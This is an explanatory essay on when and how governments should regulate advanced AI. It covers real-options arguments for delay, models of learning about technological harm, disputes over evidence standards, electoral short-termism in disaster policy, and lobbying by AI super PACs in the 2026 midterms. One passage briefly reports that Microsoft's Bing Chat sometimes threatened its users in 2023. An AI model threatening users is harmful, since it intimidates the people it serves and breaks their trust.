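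Rinehart's argument rests on real options, an idea from finance. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that owns land with copper under it can dig now or wait to see whether the price rises. Once it has dug the mine, it can't get the money back. So the mine has to earn enough to cover the cost of building it and to make up for the lost chance to wait. He argues that regulators hold a similar option. A new rule has to be good enough to justify both its direct costs and the loss of the chance to write a better one next year.

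Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. He also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. Companies dislike the uncertainty, which is one reason large ones ask for federal legislation. But he thinks a hasty, badly designed state law could be worse for them than no new law.

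Early rules can also discourage useful work. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. And a rule can favour an inferior design because that design was common when officials wrote the rule.

The comparison with finance has limits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies real options to companies adopting AI, points out that a delay is an option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime, and a real decision to make once new information arrives. A company waiting to dig its mine loses some income at worst, but a government waiting to regulate may lose much more, including the ability to act at all.

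The argument also assumes that regulating is harder to undo than waiting. This can be true, as Congress took 38 years to relax the Delaney Clause. But President Trump repealed the Biden administration's executive order on AI soon after taking office, and no president could have undone a disaster that way. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) notes that holding back a technology also preserves an option, the chance to stop it later if people discover that it is too dangerous. Both kinds of delay have option value, so option value alone doesn't determine whether to delay the rule or the technology.

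### An illustrative example

Suppose a government can regulate a new technology now at a cost of 10 and prevent all harm. The technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. Waiting costs nothing if the technology is harmless. If it is harmful and a warning comes in time, the harm is 10 and regulating later costs another 10. If no warning comes in time, the loss is 100.

If *q* is the chance of a timely warning, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × [20*q* + 100(1 − *q*)], or 20 − 16*q*. With an even chance of a warning, that cost is 12, so the government should act now. If the chance rises to 75 percent, the cost falls to 8 and the government should wait. The two choices have the same expected cost, 10, when *q* is 0.625.

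Even when acting now is the right choice, the technology turns out to be harmless four times out of five. Critics could then say that the government had wasted its money. The spending would indeed have proved unnecessary, but the decision to act would still have been right.

The threshold is sensitive to the other numbers. If the technology had a 10 percent chance of being harmful, waiting would be better with any chance of a warning. If it had a 50 percent chance of being harmful, waiting would never be better. If the loss without a warning were 1,000 instead of 100, *q* would have to exceed 0.97 for waiting to be better.

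The government may also have a third choice, which is to wait but adopt a reporting rule. Suppose *q* is 0.5, and a reporting rule that costs 1 would raise it to 0.8. Waiting with the rule would then cost 7.2 plus 1, or 8.2, which is less than regulating fully now (10) or waiting without the rule (12).

### How people learn about the danger

The example treats the chance of a warning as given. Economists have tried to explain where the information comes from and to work out how fast society should adopt a technology while still learning about it.

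*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that makes the economy grow faster but may lead to a disaster. In the model, each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one, and they learn at the same rate however much they use the technology. If a disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one.

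An industry should switch to the new technology when the output it would gain exceeds its expected loss, which is the current chance of a disaster, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the damage from being stuck. In the numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20 percent. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology are stuck with damage of one to five times their output. By the model's formula, the chance that the technology is disastrous would fall to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster. The least dangerous industries switch first, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

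That estimate assumes the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. If it adds 1.8 points, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay matters less by comparison. Dangerous industries should wait longer, but the least dangerous should still start sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18 by the same formula.

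Unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each industry would correct this. Where officials can't design such taxes, temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries can still improve on an unregulated market. They urge caution about their conclusions, and the figures of 40 and 60 years should not be used as a timetable. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users two months after its launch. The more useful result is that the safest uses should be adopted first.

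The case for going slowly depends on being able to learn whether a technology is harmful without using it. Gans calls this lab learning, and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use the technology. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 27 percent chance of also causing damage of 40 in each. Using it everywhere for one period loses 0.8 on average, but shows whether it is harmful. If people can withdraw it when it proves harmful, the two periods together are worth 6.5 on average, because there is a 73 percent chance of gaining another 10 in the second.

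If people can't withdraw the technology, using it everywhere loses 1.6 over the two periods, while using it at about 45 percent of full scale gains about 0.85. A limited trial has some chance of exposing the harm, and leaves less lasting damage than full use if it does. In this case a cautious government should allow more use than it would if it had no chance to learn.

Gans works out how the chance to learn changes the best initial speed of adoption:

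| | Harm comes to light only through use | Harm comes to light without use |
|---|---|---|
| People can withdraw the technology | Faster | No change |
| They can't, and expect more benefit than harm | Slower | Slower |
| They can't, and expect more harm than benefit | Faster, unless harm is very likely | No change |

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of this work, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it or if they are very worried. *Technology Speed Limits* allows for both kinds of learning. It describes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

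That is good evidence against the view that nothing useful could come from continuing. It is weaker evidence that the danger was small, since a decision with a 20 percent chance of going badly usually turns out well. The models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans also treat a technology as one thing whose danger people gradually discover, but AI developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones. Years of safe use are reassuring about the systems people used, but much less so about a successor with new abilities.

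### Whether advanced AI gives governments time

How easily people can stop using a model depends partly on how its developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anybody can keep a copy, and no later law can recall every copy. Even a model that a company could switch off may become hard to give up. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to abandon language models after finding that the models harm learning.

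Governments could also lose their power to intervene. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that the necessary hardware could spread too widely to monitor, better algorithms could let developers do more with less of it, or somebody could release a catastrophically dangerous model. Because nobody may recognise the point of no return, Barnett recommends acting soon to keep the ability to restrain AI development later, and he considers the burden of doing so today small. These scenarios are plausible, though he cannot say when they might happen. Still, the real-options argument requires a credible ability to act later, and Barnett gives good reasons not to take that ability for granted.

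Some dangers will give plenty of warning. If chatbots give bad medical advice, doctors and regulators can learn from the many minor cases. But an attack that depends on an ability no earlier model had may have no minor cases before it. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Rinehart thinks detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But detection helps only if there is enough time left to respond.

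Economists have studied the same choice in climate policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that it is better to act early when learning is slow and the climate could pass a tipping point quickly. By the same reasoning, governments can reasonably wait to see how chatbots affect office work before regulating that use, but they have less reason to wait for proof that a model can help somebody make a biological weapon.

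Waiting is also only useful if it produces evidence, which time alone doesn't guarantee. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies development pauses when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. If the pause ends on a fixed date, nobody can know in advance how much danger will remain, and if it ends only when the danger is low enough, nobody can know how long it will last. A government that postpones regulation until it knows more faces the same difficulty, because it can't be sure how long that will take or whether anybody will do the necessary research.

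### The dispute over evidence

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models. In an article the same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence about a risk before they commit heavily to a policy.

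Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anybody from gathering that evidence. Developers know the most about their systems, but without a legal duty to share what they know, they have reasons not to. Lawyers even advise companies against writing down dangers, because the documents might help somebody sue them. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. The threats were harmless, which made them an ideal early warning, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

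The evidence that does reach the public is also uneven. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive statements than about its subtler biases. Many supposed safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Technology companies employ or fund much of the research community. Officials who act only on existing evidence will therefore tend to neglect dangers that are hard to measure, have not happened before or would embarrass a company.

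Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. They propose 15 process measures, such as registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one.

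They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaigns of delay, and point out that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had industry ties it did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the article was wrong. The comparison with tobacco only partly fits. In 1965 tobacco companies were disputing deaths that had already happened, whereas the argument over SB 1047 was mostly about harm that had not yet happened. The ozone layer is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction prompted them to look for it.

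The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues ask for strong evidence before heavy commitments, but they also want registration, testing and incident reports. They leave open whether governments should require developers to take part. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, accepts simulations, stress tests and historical experience as evidence, alongside past harms. Under that standard, a government could act before anybody was hurt, though it would still have to judge whether laboratory tests predicted behaviour outside the laboratory.

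Rules for systems that don't exist yet may still cover the wrong ones. A rule that applies to models above a certain training cost can miss a cheap model that turns out to be dangerous and burden an expensive one that is harmless. Casper and colleagues admit that cost is a poor guide to risk, but argue that if the rule only requires registration, a mistake results in some unnecessary paperwork.

In the earlier example, suppose the full regulation has a 30 percent chance of missing the danger, in which case a harmful technology still causes a loss of 100. Acting now then costs 10 plus 0.2 × 0.3 × 100, or 16, and waiting is better as long as *q* is above 0.25. The chance that a rule will fail can therefore be enough to make a costly early rule worse than waiting. It weakens the case for the reporting rule much less, because that rule costs only 1. Even with a one-in-four chance of raising *q*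 from 0.5 to 0.8, the reporting rule would slightly reduce the expected cost of waiting, from 12 to 11.8.

Reports are useful only to officials who can understand them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) warns of information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by submitting large amounts of complex material. A small agency could easily receive more documents than its staff can check. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends rules that officials revise as they learn, which would let them drop requirements that produced nothing useful.

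Developers may also fear that reporting requirements will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but argue that it would happen because the reports had persuaded policymakers to go further. This should reassure developers only if policymakers are equally willing to relax the rules when the reports show little danger. The slow correction of the Delaney Clause suggests they may not be.

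## Elections and short time horizons

Officials who know that a danger justifies early action may still fail to act, because voters can punish them for acting. This argument assumes that preventing a harm costs money now and brings benefits later, if at all; that voters judge officials mainly by what they have seen happen; and that officials want re-election. If so, elected governments will do less to prevent harm than their citizens would want. The tendency of elected officials to favour results that voters see before the next election is called electoral short-termism.

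Suppose a harm has a 5 percent chance of occurring each year and would cause a loss of 100, and a measure that costs 20 would prevent it. Over 20 years the harm has a 64 percent chance of occurring, so the measure is well worth its cost. But the chance is about 10 percent over a two-year term, 19 percent over a four-year term, and 26 percent over a six-year term. Officials who consider only their own term will therefore compare the cost of 20 with an expected benefit of 10, 19 or 26, and only those with six-year terms would adopt the measure.

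Even this comparison overstates the political appeal of prevention, because voters see the cost of a successful measure but not the harm it prevented. An official who does nothing has an 81 percent chance of finishing a four-year term without the harm occurring, and can then take credit for saving the money.

The premise about voters is the weakest. Researchers have tested it mostly on natural disasters, because public records show what governments spent before and after each disaster and how people then voted.

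### How people voted after disasters

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly every county, they collected data on disaster damage in the three years before each election, federal spending on relief, and federal spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They then checked whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, after allowing for the county's usual voting habits and the national mood.

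When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even though each dollar reduced damage by about $7 over the following election cycle and by about $15 in total, with later savings discounted. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

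The $15 is an average for the projects the government chose to fund. Healy and Malhotra point out that if it chose the most urgent ones, the next project would save less. But that project could save much less than the average and still be worthwhile.

Comparing counties can't prove that relief caused the extra votes. Counties that had supported the president's party in the previous election also received more relief. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for this earlier support, and their results held up in several other checks, but some unmeasured difference between counties could still explain part of the link between relief and votes.

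Their results also fit the short-termism argument less well than the word "myopic" implies. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, but it should have had a larger effect if voters remembered only recent events. Preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, which the president could easily have claimed credit for, won no votes either.

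Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris, which also comes soon after a disaster. They may therefore have been responding more to personal payments than to how soon the help came. The estimate for preparedness money paid to individuals is too imprecise to show whether voters would have rewarded that as well.

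French mayors face a similar problem. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) studied municipalities whose mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020, correcting for mayors' choice of whether to run. A natural disaster reduced a mayor's chances of winning. Prevention plans reduced the damage that disasters did to municipal budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for them. They did reward investment spending and lower debt. *Are natural disasters political events for municipalities* (Morvan, 2025) found that a disaster hurt mayors less when the state officially declared it, which allows residents to claim insurance compensation, so voters seem to have responded to the money they received.

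None of this shows what voters wanted, because people can't reward a mayor for a flood plan they have never heard of, even if they would strongly approve of it.

### What voters say they want

When researchers ask people directly, most prefer disaster prevention to relief. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 percent would prioritize prevention and 20 percent would prioritize relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

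Respondents to the same survey read about a hypothetical governor seeking re-election who either had or had not increased spending on prevention or on relief. They read that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending.

Survey respondents may give the answer that sounds responsible. To check for this, Gilens and colleagues asked an open question about disaster spending before they mentioned prevention. About 30 percent of respondents brought up prevention themselves, almost as many as brought up relief. Hearing arguments for the other side hardly changed the gap between support for prevention and support for relief.

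Gilens and colleagues also looked for state ballot measures that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Between 1990 and 2022, legislatures put 11 such measures to voters at general elections, and 82 percent passed, compared with 75 percent of all measures put to voters this way. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, and some took place soon after a disaster. But voters were deciding on actual spending, so the results make it hard to believe that they are simply unwilling to pay for prevention.

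The survey and election results are compatible. Every survey respondent knew what the governor had done, and voters on the ballot measures had the proposal printed in front of them. In an ordinary election, people hear a lot about disaster relief, because the disaster is already in the news, but very little about a new drainage channel. Healy and Malhotra's data show how people vote with the information they usually have, while the survey shows how they might vote if they had more. The survey can't show whether a politician could get that information to them in a real campaign, where every other issue competes for their attention.

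Politicians may neglect disaster preparedness because they misjudge their voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. But the legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters' preferences on preparedness than on relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the same research found that legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. If so, part of the problem is that officials expect voters to punish them for spending on preparedness when voters would not. However, these are legislators' own accounts of their behaviour, and they may have reasons for neglecting preparedness that a survey would not reveal.

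Voters could also not know whether prevention works. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among respondents who got no extra information about preparedness, the median share given to it was 48 percent. Others first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million more on average. Personal experience of a disaster made no consistent difference, which counts against the idea that such experience teaches people to value prevention.

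Gilens and colleagues treat the 48 percent as evidence of strong support for preparedness, whereas Bechtel and Mannino were trying to explain why public support is not stronger. The reading by Gilens and colleagues seems closer to the truth. By Bechtel and Mannino's own figures, the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received around 3 percent of the total. People with no real opinion might choose an even split, so the exact figure of 48 percent deserves little weight. Still, the information about Katrina shifted people's choices by only $5 million, about a ninth of the gap between what they wanted and what the government did, so ignorance of the benefits cannot account for much of that gap.

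### Telling useful prevention from waste

Even well-informed voters might have a good reason not to reward prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which fully rational voters know that officials spend too little on prevention and re-elect them anyway. They would even vote against an official who spent more.

Voters don't know how likely a disaster is or what an official's motives are. A dishonest official may like prevention projects because they offer a chance to enrich friends. Suppose that 80 out of 100 officials are honest and spend on prevention only when the danger is real, which is 20 percent of the time. The other 20 always spend. On average, 16 honest officials and 20 dishonest ones will then spend on prevention, so an official who spends has only a 44 percent chance of being honest. A randomly chosen replacement would have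 an 80 percent chance, so it makes sense for voters to choose the challenger.

Officials can work this out too, so honest ones who want to stay in office will avoid spending even when the danger is real, and dishonest ones will hold back to look honest. As a result, nearly all officials win re-election and almost none prepare for the disaster. The numbers here are only illustrative, but Gailmard and Patty reach the same outcome in general form. Their model proves that prevention can go unrewarded even when voters are neither foolish nor impatient, but it can't show that this is why real voters behave as they do.

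An experiment in Malawi supports part of the explanation. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness*, asked people in a region that floods almost every year to choose between two imaginary candidates for parliament, whose descriptions varied at random. Some descriptions said only that a candidate had worked on preparedness or relief, and others also said how well it had turned out. Respondents gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts, but they valued successful preparedness about as much as successful relief. They also became more willing to reward preparedness after seeing several examples of it succeeding.

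So these voters doubted that preparedness would work. Hartmann could not establish why, but found no sign that fear of corruption was the cause. In Gilens and colleagues' survey, the risk of corruption was also one of the less persuasive reasons for preferring relief. There is therefore better evidence that voters are unsure about the results of preparedness than that they are unsure about the motives behind it.

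That uncertainty is likely to be greater for advanced AI. People in southern Malawi can see after each rainy season whether a channel carried the water away. But if a government requires safety tests and no catastrophe follows, voters can't tell whether the tests prevented one, whether the danger was never real, or whether the rule mainly protected large developers from smaller rivals, and the officials who wrote the rule may not know either.

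### Longer terms in office

If short terms cause the problem, longer terms should reduce it. A few legislatures have assigned term lengths by lottery, which allows a much fairer test than comparing countries, because countries with different terms also differ in many other ways.

Dal Bó and Rossi (2008), in *Term Length and Political Performance*, used a lottery from Argentina's return to democracy. Voters elected all 254 members of the lower house in 1983, but the constitution required half the seats to come up for election every two years. To start the cycle, parliament drew lots to give half the members two-year terms and the other half four-year terms. Dal Bó and Rossi compared the two groups during the two years when both served. They later did the same with 71 senators who had drawn terms of two, four or six years.

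Longer terms made legislators in Argentina work harder, according to *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised studies. Members of the lower house with four-year terms attended 57 percent of committee meetings, compared with 51 percent for those with two-year terms, and almost twice as many of their bills became law. On a combined measure of effort, legislators with longer terms scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the lower house and 0.46 higher in the Senate.

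Legislators who drew longer terms in the lottery did more, even though frequent elections give voters more chances to punish laziness. Campaigning does not seem to explain the difference. In the lower house, the gap did not widen in the second year, when the two-year members had to campaign. In the Senate, members with six-year terms did more than members with four-year terms even in their first two years, when neither group was running. The effect was stronger in competitive seats. Legislators in safe seats could expect to stay anyway, so the lottery made less difference to them.

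Dal Bó and Rossi conclude that legislators treat their work as an investment. Successful bills took an average of 327 days to pass after introduction, and only a quarter of members won re-election, so a legislator with a two-year term could easily do the work and leave office before it paid off.

*Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (Titiunik, 2015) found a weaker version of this in the United States. After Arkansas, Illinois and Texas redraw their electoral districts, they assign their state senators two-year or four-year terms by lot. In Texas, senators with two-year terms abstained about twice as often as those with four-year terms in the 1993 and 1995 sessions. The groups had not differed significantly before the 1993 draw. In Arkansas, two-year senators introduced an average of 21 bills, compared with 31 for four-year senators. Abstentions did not differ in Arkansas or Illinois, and the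 number of bills did not differ in Illinois or in the earlier Texas sessions.

Titiunik found no evidence that shorter terms brought senators' votes closer to their districts' views, but shorter terms did make senators raise and spend more money. In the last six months of the Illinois session, senators with two-year terms raised an average of $239,000, compared with $102,000 for those with four-year terms. Shorter terms may therefore make legislators more dependent on donors, including donors who oppose regulation.

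These lotteries are the best evidence that time horizons affect politicians. But the studies measured attendance and bills, and a hard-working legislator could devote all the extra effort to disaster relief, or to a tax break for a local employer, rather than to prevention. Titiunik also warns that the results come from comparing members of the same chamber, and that giving every member a longer term might change how they deal with one another. Longer terms also make voters wait longer to remove a bad official. None of these studies tested whether legislators with more time do more about distant dangers, so it would be rash to propose constitutional change for that reason.

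### Organised interests

A rival explanation is lobbying. Suppose a rule would cost five AI developers $200 million each and give 300 million people a benefit worth $10 each. The total benefit would be $3 billion, three times the total cost. But each developer has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anybody will spend an evening writing to a legislator for $10. The economist Mancur Olson made this reasoning famous in *The Logic of Collective Action*.

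Short time horizons and organised opposition call for different remedies. Longer terms or better-informed voters would help with short time horizons, even where nobody lobbies. Against organised opposition, even patient and well-informed voters could lose, because few of them will change their vote over a single rule. Lobbying does not seem to fully explain weak disaster policy, since the United States has underfunded flood defences for decades although no powerful industry campaigns against them in general. Olson's reasoning still helps explain why direct payments win votes, since a farmer who receives a cheque notices it more than a taxpayer who contributed a few cents.

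Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between officials who are learning about a technology and companies that are gaining political influence. Governments learn what a technology does mainly by watching people use it, but wider use also makes the industry larger and more powerful. By the time officials know which rule they want, the industry may be strong enough to block it. This is a serious objection to the idea that governments can delay regulation whenever they like.

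In Callander's account, an industry's political power comes from the number of people whose livelihoods depend on it, public sympathy, money, and supporters in the places that decide elections. A rich industry can be weak in the other three. Callander also expects early entrants to use their influence against later rivals by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own methods. Newcomers would then copy the established approach to avoid becoming a target, and better approaches, possibly including a safer way of building AI, might go unexplored.

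Callander suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry grows stronger, or keeping the companies with the most money separate from those with the most employees and public goodwill. The second idea would require the government to reorganise a large industry, which is much harder than passing a testing rule. The chapter also does not estimate how quickly economic size turns into political power. Its main example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. AI companies tried something similar two years later, and the results give some idea of how much political influence money alone can buy.

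### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Cryptocurrency and AI campaign groups spent $250 million on the November 2026 congressional elections, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Most of these groups were super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't donate to candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, opposed strict regulation and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. A rival network, Public First, supported regulation.

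*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending for the Intercept, a news site. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which reported the Intercept's figures. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 percent, on the congressional candidate Alex Bores, some of it to support him and some to oppose him. Bores was a member of the New York State Assembly who had written a bill to regulate AI.

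Bores lost in June. One defeat in a contested primary doesn't show that the money decided it, and Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. But campaign money can influence legislators without changing any result. Others who were thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could see that they might be targeted too, and if that deters them, the group may not need to spend money opposing them.

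The general election made that threat less convincing. White found that the groups won every race their candidates were already certain to win, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Their biggest bet of the general election failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

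Public First had an interest in saying so, and candidates lose for many reasons besides who paid for their advertisements. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, and only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. So the results are weak evidence of what a determined effort in close races would have achieved. A campaign group's win rate is also a poor measure of its influence, because spending on a candidate who is certain to win still buys gratitude, which may help when a bill comes to a vote.

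Sledge reported before the election that the groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Callander's four sources of power help explain the change. AI developers have plenty of money, but they employ few people and much of the public dislikes them. Such an industry can do well when voters aren't paying attention, but has more trouble once they are.

Voters had started to pay attention to AI because it was already affecting them. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 after linking high utility bills to data centres and promising to make the centres "pay their fair share", according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York promised higher taxes on data centres in her campaign. In Michigan, the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed published an AI plan that The New Republic's *A Michigan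 Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* described as going further than Senator Bernie Sanders's proposals. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* says that popular debate in 2025 was largely about machines taking people's work and treating them without dignity.

The simple version of short-termism therefore fits AI badly, because it assumes that problems will appear after the official has left office, and some problems with AI have appeared within a single term. More serious harm could arrive just as quickly. If the yearly chance of the harm in the earlier example were 20 percent instead of 5, it would occur within a two-year term 36 percent of the time and within a four-year term 59 percent of the time. Even an official who cared only about the current term would then find the measure worthwhile.

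Such officials would have to believe the 20 percent figure, though, and voters would still not see the disaster that the measure prevented. Voters also can do no more to punish a politician than remove them from office, whether the disaster costs a billion dollars or a thousand times as much. Like a judgment-proof company, an official therefore has too little reason to guard against the largest disasters.

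The campaign followed the pattern found in the disaster studies. Candidates competed to offer relief from a cost that voters could see on their electricity bills. A tax on data centres does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and a politician could satisfy most of the public anger about AI without addressing that problem. Public concern may still help, because legislators who no longer fear the industry's money can add safety rules to the legislation that voters want.

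There may be little time to pass AI legislation. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advises people who want it to prepare for the period right after the midterms and to pass something before the next primaries begin. Once they do, legislators will again have to think about challengers from their own party and who might pay for ads against them.

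## Crises and public attention as triggers of regulation

Officials who gain little from preventing harm still sometimes pass strong safety laws, many of them after a disaster. Political scientists have three main theories about the timing. Thomas Birkland focuses on the disaster itself, John Kingdon on the proposals that are ready when one strikes, and Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones on how few problems a government can attend to at once.

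### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Birkland later gave it a stricter definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out and applies Birkland's version. Under this definition, the event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must cause harm or reveal that harm is possible, mainly to a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will have any effect.

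Many crises have no effect on policy. DeLeo and colleagues report that a single disaster usually changes little, while repeated experience of the same problem is more likely to change policy. On bitterly contested subjects, each side floods the debate with its own explanation, which is why school shootings in the United States get enormous attention but often lead to no new policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups then often tried to widen the debate or contain it.

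If Birkland is right, new policy should come soon after a crisis, while the press and the public are still watching, or not at all. His theory predicts much less about the quality of the law than about its timing. DeLeo and colleagues warn that passing a law after a disaster doesn't show that officials learned anything, since many such laws just give more money to existing programmes.

They also tested the COVID-19 pandemic against the definition and found that it didn't fit, because it spread over months, experts had expected something like it, and it struck almost everywhere. The pandemic profoundly affected what Congress and the press discussed, but by 2021 it had produced few lessons that governments could apply to similar hazards. Officials usually learn about slow problems through statistics. The distinction between slow problems and disasters isn't sharp, though, because bad figures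 that accumulate quickly enough can have much the same effect as a disaster.

### Policy windows

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal can pass because attention, a solution and political will coincide. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains why Kingdon treated these as three separate streams. Attention jumps from one problem to another within weeks. Solutions take years because specialists circulate and modify proposals until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Political will depends on elections, interest groups and the public mood.

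Public attention moves on before anyone can design a law from scratch, so officials choose from existing proposals. Advocates keep their proposals ready and wait for a suitable problem. A disaster or a change of government can open a policy window, a period when a proposal has a chance of being adopted. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window closes when the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges.

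The theory therefore implies that a disaster should produce little policy change if no proposal is ready, and that a law passed during a policy window should resemble what specialists had already prepared, which may even have been for a different problem. The theory's weakness is that it is so easy to apply, because whenever a law passes, a researcher can say afterwards that the streams must have met. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that used it between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, and ask whether anyone can define its parts precisely enough to measure what each does.

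### Long stability and sudden change

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) begins with the fact that governments, like people, can give their full attention to only a few things at once. They leave most subjects to small communities of officials, companies and experts, who make minor adjustments out of public view. An interest that dominates such a community has a policy monopoly, usually supported by a simple and favourable public image. Civilian nuclear power had a policy monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical skill. The monopoly began to collapse once opponents persuaded people to associate nuclear power with danger.

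Pressure for policy change can build for years with little visible effect. Then a shock, sometimes a fairly small one, brings in new participants, and each group's reaction encourages the others. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it rose together during a period of riots in American cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they can't tell whether coverage, concern or hearings were the main cause, because each reinforced the others.

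Under this theory, long waits and sudden jumps in regulation are normal, but nobody can predict which event will trigger the next jump. The new institutions tend to survive after public attention fades. This helps if the resulting law is sound, but the next chance to correct a flawed one may be decades away.

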